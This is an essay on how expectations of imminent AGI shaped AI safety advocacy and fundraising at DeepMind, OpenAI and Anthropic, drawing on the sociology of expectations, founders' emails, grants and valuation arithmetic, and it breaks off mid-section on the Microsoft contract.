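# The expectation of imminent AGI in AI safety advocacy and frontier lab fundraising

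## How can an expectation about a technology shape what happens?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across the full range of cognitive work. Since about 2010, a growing number of people have come to think it may arrive within years rather than many decades. Some of them warn about the technology and ask donors to fund research that might make it safer, while others are trying to build it and ask investors for capital to build it sooner. A grant application for work on keeping AI systems under human control and a pitch for a new data centre can both open with the claim that human-level AI is close, and both become much less persuasive if that claim is wrong.

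Sociologists of technology have studied how expectations about a technology influence what happens since the early 1990s, mostly in medicine and industrial research. Their ideas apply fairly well to AI.

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Critics such as Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the term has no clear meaning. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little unless readers know which definition the forecaster is using. The term *transformative AI* avoids part of this problem because it is defined by effects. It means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated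 milestone will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities by date (say, 10% by one year and 50% by a later one) instead of a single year.

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *safety organisation* is a group outside those companies that works mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, through research, evaluation or advocacy. The gravest of these is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Frontier labs also employ safety researchers, so the people who warn about AI and the people who build it are not entirely separate groups.

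### Looking at the future instead of into it

The sociology of expectations studies what people do with a forecast in the present, whereas most arguments about AGI timelines concern whether the forecasts are right. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) examined a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (filters that separate liquids and gases), and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. In all three cases, statements about what a technology would do protected work that had not yet produced results, and even created demand for more of that work.

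Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that scholars should study how people use ideas about the future to gather resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict it. They argue that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can demonstrate its usefulness but it still needs funding. AGI fits this description only partly, because frontier labs already sell working products, but their investors are also paying for the prospect of a milestone the labs have not yet reached.

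According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), the central idea of the sociology of expectations is that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. The usual reference for the field is a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

This approach deliberately leaves out whether the promised technology can work. A sociologist can use nearly the same words to describe the promise of a vaccine that worked and the promise of a machine that could never work, because both promises brought in money and staff. Judging whether the money was well spent requires different evidence.

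### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004) describe this process as a cycle in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*.

An expectation about a technology begins as a vague picture of a possible future, such as one where membranes replace older ways of purifying chemicals, or where a machine does the work of a scientist. The vagueness helps at this stage because a chemist, an investor and a minister can each see something they want in the picture.

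If enough people take the picture seriously, it gets what these scholars call a protected space, which in practice means a budget, a team and a period of years in which nobody expects a profit. In return, funders want to know exactly what the technology will do and by when, so the researchers have to turn the loose picture into specific functions and milestones, and then deliver them.

The pressure also reaches people who made no promises about the technology. Engineers in the membrane field kept asking what Shell was planning, what Japan's government programmes contained and how far Californian companies had got, and they talked about missing out. Each firm treated the others' spending as evidence that the field was real, and its own spending then became evidence for the rest. One interviewee even took the sociologist's visit as a sign that membrane technology was worth attention, because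 a university was sending someone to write its history.

Then results arrive, often late. Funders may withdraw, or proponents may revive the promise with new dates and a narrower aim, and the cycle starts again. Borup and Konrad note that repeated rounds sometimes close the gap between the promise and the work. Sometimes the whole expectation collapses, then returns after a few years in the same or a revised form.

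Expectations have shaped AI research before. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, traced the field from 1955 onwards and interviewed 25 specialists in the United Kingdom. Early researchers promised machines that would think like people, but their sponsors cared more about industrial and military uses. After the researchers overpromised on short-term results, the sponsors' requirements gradually pulled the field towards narrower applications. Funding and trust fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1990s, periods that specialists call "AI winters". Galanos distrusts the metaphor, partly because useful AI work continued through both winters and partly because it implies that another must follow.

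The cycle partly explains how one expectation can support two kinds of institution. Suppose a credible company announces that AGI is five years away. A rival company's board now has to explain why it is not building AGI. A government has to explain why it has nobody studying the dangers, and a philanthropist who worries about human extinction has a reason to fund the people who do. The same promise has created a requirement to build AGI and a requirement to protect against it, and neither requirement depends on the motives of the people responding to the other.

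A *promissory claim* is a claim about a technology's future that someone uses to obtain resources now. The term describes the claim's purpose, so a promissory claim can still be true.

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer had convinced many specialists that pig organs were nearly ready. One British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996, but the trials did not happen. The specialists whom Brown and Michael interviewed afterwards were somewhat embarrassed by their earlier confidence, and they disagreed about what to learn from it. A kidney surgeon thought that stem cells, the next great hope, would face fewer biological obstacles. A biotechnology researcher who had a lead role at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish centre known for cloning, predicted that stem cells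 would run into the "same brick walls", and added that gene therapy had more or less died.

Regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, and surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024. The sceptics who wrote gene therapy off were wrong, but the optimists of the 1990s were also badly wrong about timing, which was probably the error that mattered to an investor or a patient in 1996.

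Brown and Michael also warn against a circular argument that this sort of history invites. People often treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is immature, and then treat its immaturity as a reason to discount the hopes. Intense excitement about AGI is weak evidence about whether AGI is near or far away.

### Forecasts that change their own odds

A forecast is *performative* when it changes what people do and, as a result, how likely it is to come true. An invented example shows how this can happen, and how easily an observer could think a forecast is performative when it isn't.

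Suppose a small company hopes to build a new kind of battery within ten years. With no outside money, it has a 10% chance of succeeding. Every $100 million of investment adds 5 percentage points, at least up to a few hundred million. Investors trust the founder's stated probability of success and put in $10 million for each percentage point.

The founder announces 30%. Investors respond with $300 million, which raises the true chance of success from 10% to 25%. The founder has exaggerated, but the company is now two and a half times as likely to succeed as it would have been if the founder had said nothing. A scrupulous founder who announced the original 10% would have been too low, because investors would have supplied $100 million and raised the chance to 15%. If the founder announces a chance of *p* percent, the true chance becomes 10 + 0.5*p* percent, so the announcement is exactly right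 only when *p* is 20.

In another version of the example, the only difference is that the battery depends on a compound that is either stable or not, and the company can already afford the single test that will settle it. The founder announces a 30% chance of success, investors put in $300 million, the company hires hundreds of people and newspapers write about it, but the true chance is still 10%.

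The two cases differ in whether money can remove the obstacle, but the funding rounds, the hiring and the founder's confidence look the same in both, so studying the fundraising can't show which case it is. Much of the disagreement over AGI is about whether money can remove the obstacles to building it. People who think that more computing power and more researchers reliably produce more capable systems should expect the forecast to be partly self-fulfilling. Those who think that current methods lack some essential idea should expect the money to buy much less, unless it also pays for finding the idea.

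A warning is meant to make the outcome it predicts less likely. If an engineer says that a dam has a 30% chance of failing this winter, and the town repairs it, the dam will probably hold. The forecast may then look foolish because people acted on it. Safety advocates hope their warnings about existential risk will work the same way. But they argue both that AGI may come soon and that it may be catastrophic if nobody prepares. Persuading the public of both claims may lower the odds of catastrophe by prompting precautions, while raising the odds of early AGI by giving investors a reason to hurry. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

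Doubt can also shape what happens to a technology. Brown and Michael point out that when the Roslin researcher told interviewers to expect disappointment from stem cells, the remark was itself part of the resistance that a new field has to overcome. Similarly, a funder or minister may act on a prominent scientist's claim that AGI is a fantasy.

### Who speaks for the future, and how surely

Some people's forecasts direct more money than others'. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who studied synthetic biology, used the term *vanguard vision* for a future put forward by a small group at the leading edge of a technology. According to Barkett, such a group claims both early knowledge and the authority to say which futures are possible, which are desirable and which people should avoid. Its members exercise that authority in public, through essays, speeches and demonstrations. Barkett applies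 the term to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. It arguably also fits some safety advocates, who build no frontier models but have done a great deal to define which futures to avoid.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, described a pattern known as the *certainty trough*, in which uncertainty about a technology is high among the people closest to the work, low among those at a middle distance and high again among those far away. Those who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they have seen experiments fail and know how many judgement calls lie behind a clean result. People far away are uncertain because they distrust the institution, back a rival technology or object on moral or political grounds. The users of the knowledge, who are in the middle, rely on the results without seeing how anyone obtained them and are the most confident.

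Brown and Michael found something similar in their interviews, but they add that the trough shrinks over time. As the problems of xenotransplantation became public, fewer people remained sure of it. They also had to explain why scientists at the centre of a field often make very confident promises. Their answer is that a scientist may be both a researcher, who knows the doubts, and an entrepreneur, who uses the research to attract investment and can speak with a user's certainty without feeling any contradiction.

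This is plausible, but it makes the pattern hard to refute, because any confident insider can be said to be acting as an entrepreneur at the time. Brown and Michael call their evidence a small snapshot, and it comes from one branch of medicine. For AI, the trough is better used as a caution than as a law. An investor, grantmaker or official who depends on frontier labs for information is in the middle of the graph, and may well have picked up the conclusion without the doubts that came with it.

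Their account of incentives seems to me the more useful part for AI companies, or at least the easier to check.

Entrepreneurs gain immediately when a bold promise raises the value of their shares. If the promise fails years later, investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the loss, and the entrepreneurs may have moved on to another field by then. Brown and Michael conclude that little in this system restrains exaggeration.

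### Shared belief, sincerity, exaggeration and coordination

Accusations about AGI tend to run together four things that need different evidence.

A *shared expectation* exists when many people hold roughly the same view of the future. They may have read the same results, or they may be watching one another, as the membrane firms did. A *coordinated campaign* requires people to agree to promote the view together. Similar statements from several companies are good evidence of a shared expectation but poor evidence of a coordinated campaign. Anyone who alleges a campaign should be able to point to meetings, messages or payments.

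*Sincere belief* is what a speaker actually thinks. Outsiders can only infer it, for example from whether private remarks match public ones, or from whether the speaker gives something up for the belief. *Exaggeration* is a gap between what someone says and what that person's beliefs or evidence support. Many of the specialists Galanos interviewed admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to secure money from investors and other funders. They also complained that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear too much. These specialists were based in the UK, and most of the period Galanos studied came before the current boom, so their admissions are not evidence that anyone at a frontier lab exaggerates. They do show that a researcher can believe in a goal and still exaggerate how soon it will be reached when seeking funding. A sincere forecast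 can also be wrong, as those of transplant specialists in the 1990s were.

People with different motives can also push for the same rule without coordinating. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern *bootleggers and Baptists* in a 1983 essay. In parts of the American South, laws banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a reason they could state in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial interest in keeping the bans, which closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists could help the bootleggers without meeting them or knowing that they were helping.

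Such an alliance can affect the details of a rule as well as its chances of passing. After the United States amended its Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal both favoured requiring new power stations to install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they could have cut pollution by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. The environmentalists got pollution controls, and the eastern producers kept customers they might have lost under a simple emissions limit.

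In an AI version, a safety organisation that fears a catastrophe might ask for a costly licence for anyone who trains a very large model. A frontier lab might support the licence while its lawyers know that smaller rivals would struggle to pay for it. Yandle's idea gives a reason to look closely at who drafted the terms and who can afford them. It does not show that the licence is a bad idea or that the lab's fears are fake, since the same executive may both dread the technology and profit from the rule.

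## How did safety advocates and AI companies come to share the belief that AGI is near?

The people who warned about AGI and the people who set out to build it met often between 2000 and 2022, at conferences and parties, and in one case they were housemates. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, by contrast, never had to meet. Several founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the warnings before they started their companies, and some of the companies' earliest backers were investors who feared AGI.

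### The warnings before the companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, at first wanted to hasten "the singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin improving themselves, according to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). In 2000, two early supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, gave him money to set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (McGill, 2025). Around 2001, the institute published a guess that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. This was a clear example of a promissory claim, and the tiny non-profit that made it later became the best-known source of warnings about AI.

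Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to think that a machine much smarter than its makers would, by default, pursue goals incompatible with their survival. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, turned to working out how to prevent that.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later taught at Oxford, argued in a 1998 paper that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the dangers but was cautious about dates. Bostrom reported surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and he thought they had put too little weight on later dates.

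The case for alarm and the case for building AGI share most of their steps. If thinking is a kind of computation, a machine can in principle do it as well as a person. A machine that is good at AI research could then improve its successors, and whoever had the first such machine might gain a lead that nobody could close. The machine's goals would matter more than almost anything else. Yudkowsky and Bostrom supplied this argument, and readers who accepted it could conclude either that nobody should build the machine until people know how to control it, or that a careful group should build it before a careless one does.

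### DeepMind finds its first backers

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began funding Yudkowsky in 2005. In 2006 Thiel, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI's future, according to McGill. Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, and the company needed money. Hassabis then met Thiel through the conference, according to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people.

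Demis Hassabis prepared for a year to meet Peter Thiel. At a party in Thiel's house, he talked about why strong chess players value the tension between the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to hear DeepMind's pitch the next day. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reported, citing the *New York Times*. Hagey adds that Yudkowsky had inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel.

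DeepMind's founders were themselves concerned about the danger. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. Thiel's motives were less tied to safety. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, attributes Thiel's investment partly to a taste for unpopular bets. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

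Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made a fortune from Skype, got involved with DeepMind because he feared AI. He doubted the warnings about it until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a restaurant at San Francisco's airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He then became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board. Tallinn has since clarified that he missed the first round, and that his fund bought into the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He told Semafor his strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care".

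Tallinn's 1% stake was too small to displace much other investment. DeepMind ran short of money, and Hassabis, who disliked fundraising, sold the company to Google in 2014. Google now owned the lab Tallinn had hoped to influence, though it had promised the founders an ethics board.

The advocates' influence is clearer in who started companies explicitly devoted to AGI, and who funded their first years, than in the broader growth of deep learning. Google had started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Andrew Ng, who helped found it, publicly dismissed fears of superintelligence. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and large companies would have spent heavily on them even without Yudkowsky's conferences.

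### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind. By his account, he used to stay at Google co-founder Larry Page's house and argue with him late into the night about AI safety. Musk thought Page did not take it seriously, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of this quarrel. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, suspects he would have found another reason to start his own lab. According to another comment there, Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, both read *Superintelligence* and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

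Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made their early correspondence public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project succeeded.

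A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also had a letter about regulation ready, but suggested publishing it only once the project was under way, because he could then present it as the thinking of someone who was building AI himself and expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

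Altman gave no date for AGI in either message. He relied on the fear that Google would get there first, which only required AGI to be close enough that Google might be working towards it. The emails were private, so he was not performing for the public, but the one that set out his worry was also a pitch to a rich man who already feared Google.

OpenAI's founders announced more money than they raised. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, who was helping to set up the lab, sent Musk a draft announcement that gave its funding as $100 million. Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI launched in December with the $1 billion figure and with Thiel among its named backers, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. In February 2016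 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, an exhibit in The Tech Emails Files shows. By OpenAI's own account, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), Musk ended up giving the non-profit under $45 million and everyone else together gave a little over $90 million, which adds up to roughly a seventh of the announced commitment.

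The mission probably did more to attract recruits than the billion dollars. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. The first offers were $175,000 a year, while one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab. When DeepMind prepared counter-offers, Altman reported that the new staff were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He still raised their salaries by $100,000 each the day after the launch.

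On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI was announced, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous. The correspondent referred him to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The essay considers a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. In that case, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely agreed. He replied that the lab should become less open as AGI approached, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". The warning changed what they planned to publish, but none of them suggested that it was a reason not to build AGI.

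OpenAI's founders also disagreed at first about how near AGI was. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He said that top people produce those ideas and that large computer clusters mattered less.

By July 2017 his view had changed considerably. He told Musk and Brockman that slow computers might explain all past failures, and that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to finish large experiments in seven to ten days. In as little as four years, he wrote, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the algorithm would then take two to four more years of experiments on that scale. Those estimates put the earliest plausible date for AGI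 between 2023 and 2025.

Sutskever proposed that OpenAI expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the next year, and then increase its spending exponentially. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. OpenAI had needed a few dozen brilliant people when he believed that ideas were the obstacle, but now that he believed computing power would lead to the ideas, it needed more capital than donors were likely to supply, and the founders began designing a company that could take investment.

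Fear over who would control AGI had helped lead OpenAI's founders to start a rival to Google, but by September 2017 it had divided them. That month, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control of AGI, and reminded him that they had created OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

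### Open Philanthropy buys a seat on the board

OpenAI's next large supporter came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, lists the same grant. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance.

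In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, though he did not think AGI was probably close. The case for the grant needed little more than that. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI did come within twenty years, work on its risks would turn out to be disproportionately important, and OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore considered an early, close relationship with OpenAI worth paying for, even if transformative AI was unlikely to come that soon. Open Philanthropy said openly that it would invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

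The same reasoning favours builders over critics, because a donor who cares most about the futures in which AGI comes early will tend to want a place inside the lab nearest to building it. Seven months after its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

Open Philanthropy had itself thought that OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely might be dangerous, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as its director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties could have biased its judgment of the lab's "value-alignment."

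Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticized Open Philanthropy for giving OpenAI $30 million, which he calculated was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the grant, namely a respected donor's endorsement of it as a safety project. That was a reasonable reading in 2017, because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding. But its non-profit actually raised only about $135 million, and the grant equaled about a fifth of that, so OpenAI may well have wanted the cash too. The endorsement would have been valuable either way, particularly for hiring people who worried about AI.

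A reply under *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the grant, describing Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than to a sale. OpenAI already existed, and the reply rejects the idea that the grant created it. It says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them, but concedes that anyone would struggle to show what a single board member changed. That concession counts against the grant as well as for it, because Open Philanthropy had expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which was the part outsiders could least easily check.

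### The departure that created Anthropic

Amodei and his colleagues produced much of the evidence that persuaded others AGI might be close. At OpenAI they worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in January 2020 several of them published a paper on "scaling laws", which found that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. That result let developers roughly estimate what it would cost to act on Sutskever's 2017 hunch. It also made money more useful to anyone trying to build AGI, including people with no interest in safety.

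By 2021 OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. That year seven of its former employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group had left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) counts eleven people because it includes other early recruits as well as the founders.

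Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a non-profit concerned with the long-term future). The company did not say how much each invested. In the announcement, it sought support to build large AI systems that people could steer and understand, but it did not use the term AGI or give a date for its arrival. Two years later, in a statement of its views on safety, Anthropic wrote that AI might begin to have an impact like that of the industrial revolution within the coming decade.

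The founders built such systems themselves partly for scientific reasons. Some abilities and failures appear only in large models, so a researcher confined to small ones may study the wrong problems. Large models cost a lot to train, so a safety group that wants to examine them must either depend on a company or become one. The founders also thought that if powerful AI was coming anyway, people who worried about it should be at the frontier, where they could show rivals that careful development was commercially possible.

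In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, announced that it had raised $580 million in its second round, almost five times as much as in its first. The money was to fund research into how both abilities and safety problems emerge at scale. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the round. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but Moskovitz was not among the named investors. According to Tallinn, FTX invested about $500 million without voting rights, which would be about 70% of everything Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

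Tallinn had doubts about his investment in Anthropic from the beginning. He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He spoke to Yudkowsky and to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, about the investment around the time he made it, and worried about seeming to approve. He declined a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long taken part in debates about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, bias his own judgement with a financial stake, or take part in something he thought increased existential risk.

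Tallinn answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic would have raised about as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He may be right, since several other companies started by former OpenAI staff raised money easily. If so, his investment did little to speed up the race, but it also did little to make a safer lab possible, and any benefit has to come from what a worried investor could change from inside. He acknowledges that sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit.

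By 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, but kept it from the public. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that the founders feared starting a race, and Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released Claude much earlier. Holding it back cost the company business, which makes the decision some of the better evidence that the founders believed what they said about danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March.

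## How do frontier labs use the expectation of AGI to raise capital?

In April 2023, a month after it opened Claude to customers, Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion from investors over two years. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of accounts the company published later. The $5 billion was about 120 times that revenue, so anyone who invested was betting that AI would become far more capable than it was then.

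### What a small chance is worth

Investors can price such a bet by its expected value, the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lab's existing products are worth $30 billion, and AGI would make its owner worth $10 trillion on the day it arrived. An investor thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods lead to AGI, a 20% chance that this lab gets there first if they do, and a 50% chance that the winner then keeps most of the profits. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5% chance of the $10 trillion.

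The investor also wants a return of 15% a year for tying up money in something so risky. At that rate, $10 trillion in three years is worth about $6.6 trillion today, and $10 trillion in 15 years is worth $1.2 trillion. If the lab also has to sell a tenth of itself every year to pay for computers, the stake held by today's shareholders will shrink to 73% of its original size after three years and 21% after 15.

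| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of $10 trillion on arrival | $6,575 billion | $1,229 billion |
| Multiplied by a 5% chance | $329 billion | $61 billion |
| Left for today's shareholders after yearly share sales | $240 billion | $13 billion |

The chance of AGI is worth eight times as much as the lab's existing products if AGI is three years away, but less than half as much as those products if AGI is 15 years away, even though the investor's estimate of the lab's chances is the same in both cases. An investor who thinks the two dates equally likely, and then shifts ten percentage points of probability from the later date to the earlier one, should pay about $27 billion more, before counting the share sales.

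The price depends even more on whether rivals can catch up with the winner. If they could copy AGI within a year or two, competition would lower what anyone could charge for it, and the prize might be $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Every figure in the table would then fall by 90%.

All of these inputs are guesses, and there are no past AGIs to check them against. A diversified investor can still sensibly make a bet that will probably fail, provided the 5% is roughly right. If the true figure is 0.5%, the same reasoning leads the investor to overpay tenfold, and the mistake may not be apparent for several years.

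### The 2023 pitch deck

TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck Anthropic was showing investors that April. Anthropic planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available and cost $1 billion over 18 months. The company wrote that such models could begin to "automate large portions of the economy". It told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

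That last claim affects the price most, because it raises the share of the profits that a winner could expect to keep. It also gives investors a deadline, since money that arrived in 2027 would be too late to put a new company in the lead. Anthropic could make this argument without giving a date for AGI. Investors only had to believe that the company with the best model would stay ahead, because it would earn the most money and could use it to pay for the next model.

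Other labs could make the same claim, however. If the backers of three labs all believe that the leaders of 2026 will be impossible to catch, they will fund three labs to reach the frontier, and none is then likely to pull away. So far the race has been closer to this outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the industry closely, writes in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, near the end of the period the company had singled out.

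### Two essays from the chief executives

In the autumn of 2024 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay on what AI would do for humanity. *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman, appeared on 23 September and combines a prediction with an argument for capital spending. Altman thought it possible that superintelligence would arrive in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. He also argued that unless people built enough chips and power stations, AI would become a scarce resource that nations fought over and that mostly the rich could use.

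Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and was ten times as long. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he pictured as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the dangers, he described the earlier one as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

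Barkett compared the two essays and found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each author makes prophecies while denying being a prophet. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, as if nobody had chosen it. Both concede real dangers but remain optimistic throughout. Both also make companies like theirs seem necessary to a good outcome while hardly mentioning that these companies sell anything. Rivals normally try to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the position both firms are in.

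A sceptic might explain the essays as signals to investors and regulators, with talk of inevitability supporting the share price and talk of curing disease making strict rules less likely. Barkett accepts this explanation but thinks it is incomplete, because the essays also create the authority they seem to express. A chief executive who writes as a steward of humanity's future helps to establish that this job exists and that he holds it.

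Barkett compares only two documents, both by people who run AGI companies. A control would strengthen the comparison, since an essay on AGI by a philosopher with no financial stake in it might well contain the same four moves. Altman and Amodei had also absorbed many of the same ideas about superintelligence years earlier, which could explain their similar rhetoric. Barkett acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether an audience believed what it read. OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new investment at a $157 billion valuation nine days after Altman's essay appeared, but investors negotiate rounds of that size over weeks or months, so the essay is unlikely to have persuaded many of them.

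### AGI as a contract term

The pitch deck and the essays used advanced AI as a reason to invest, but under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, some of Microsoft's rights would end once AGI was achieved.

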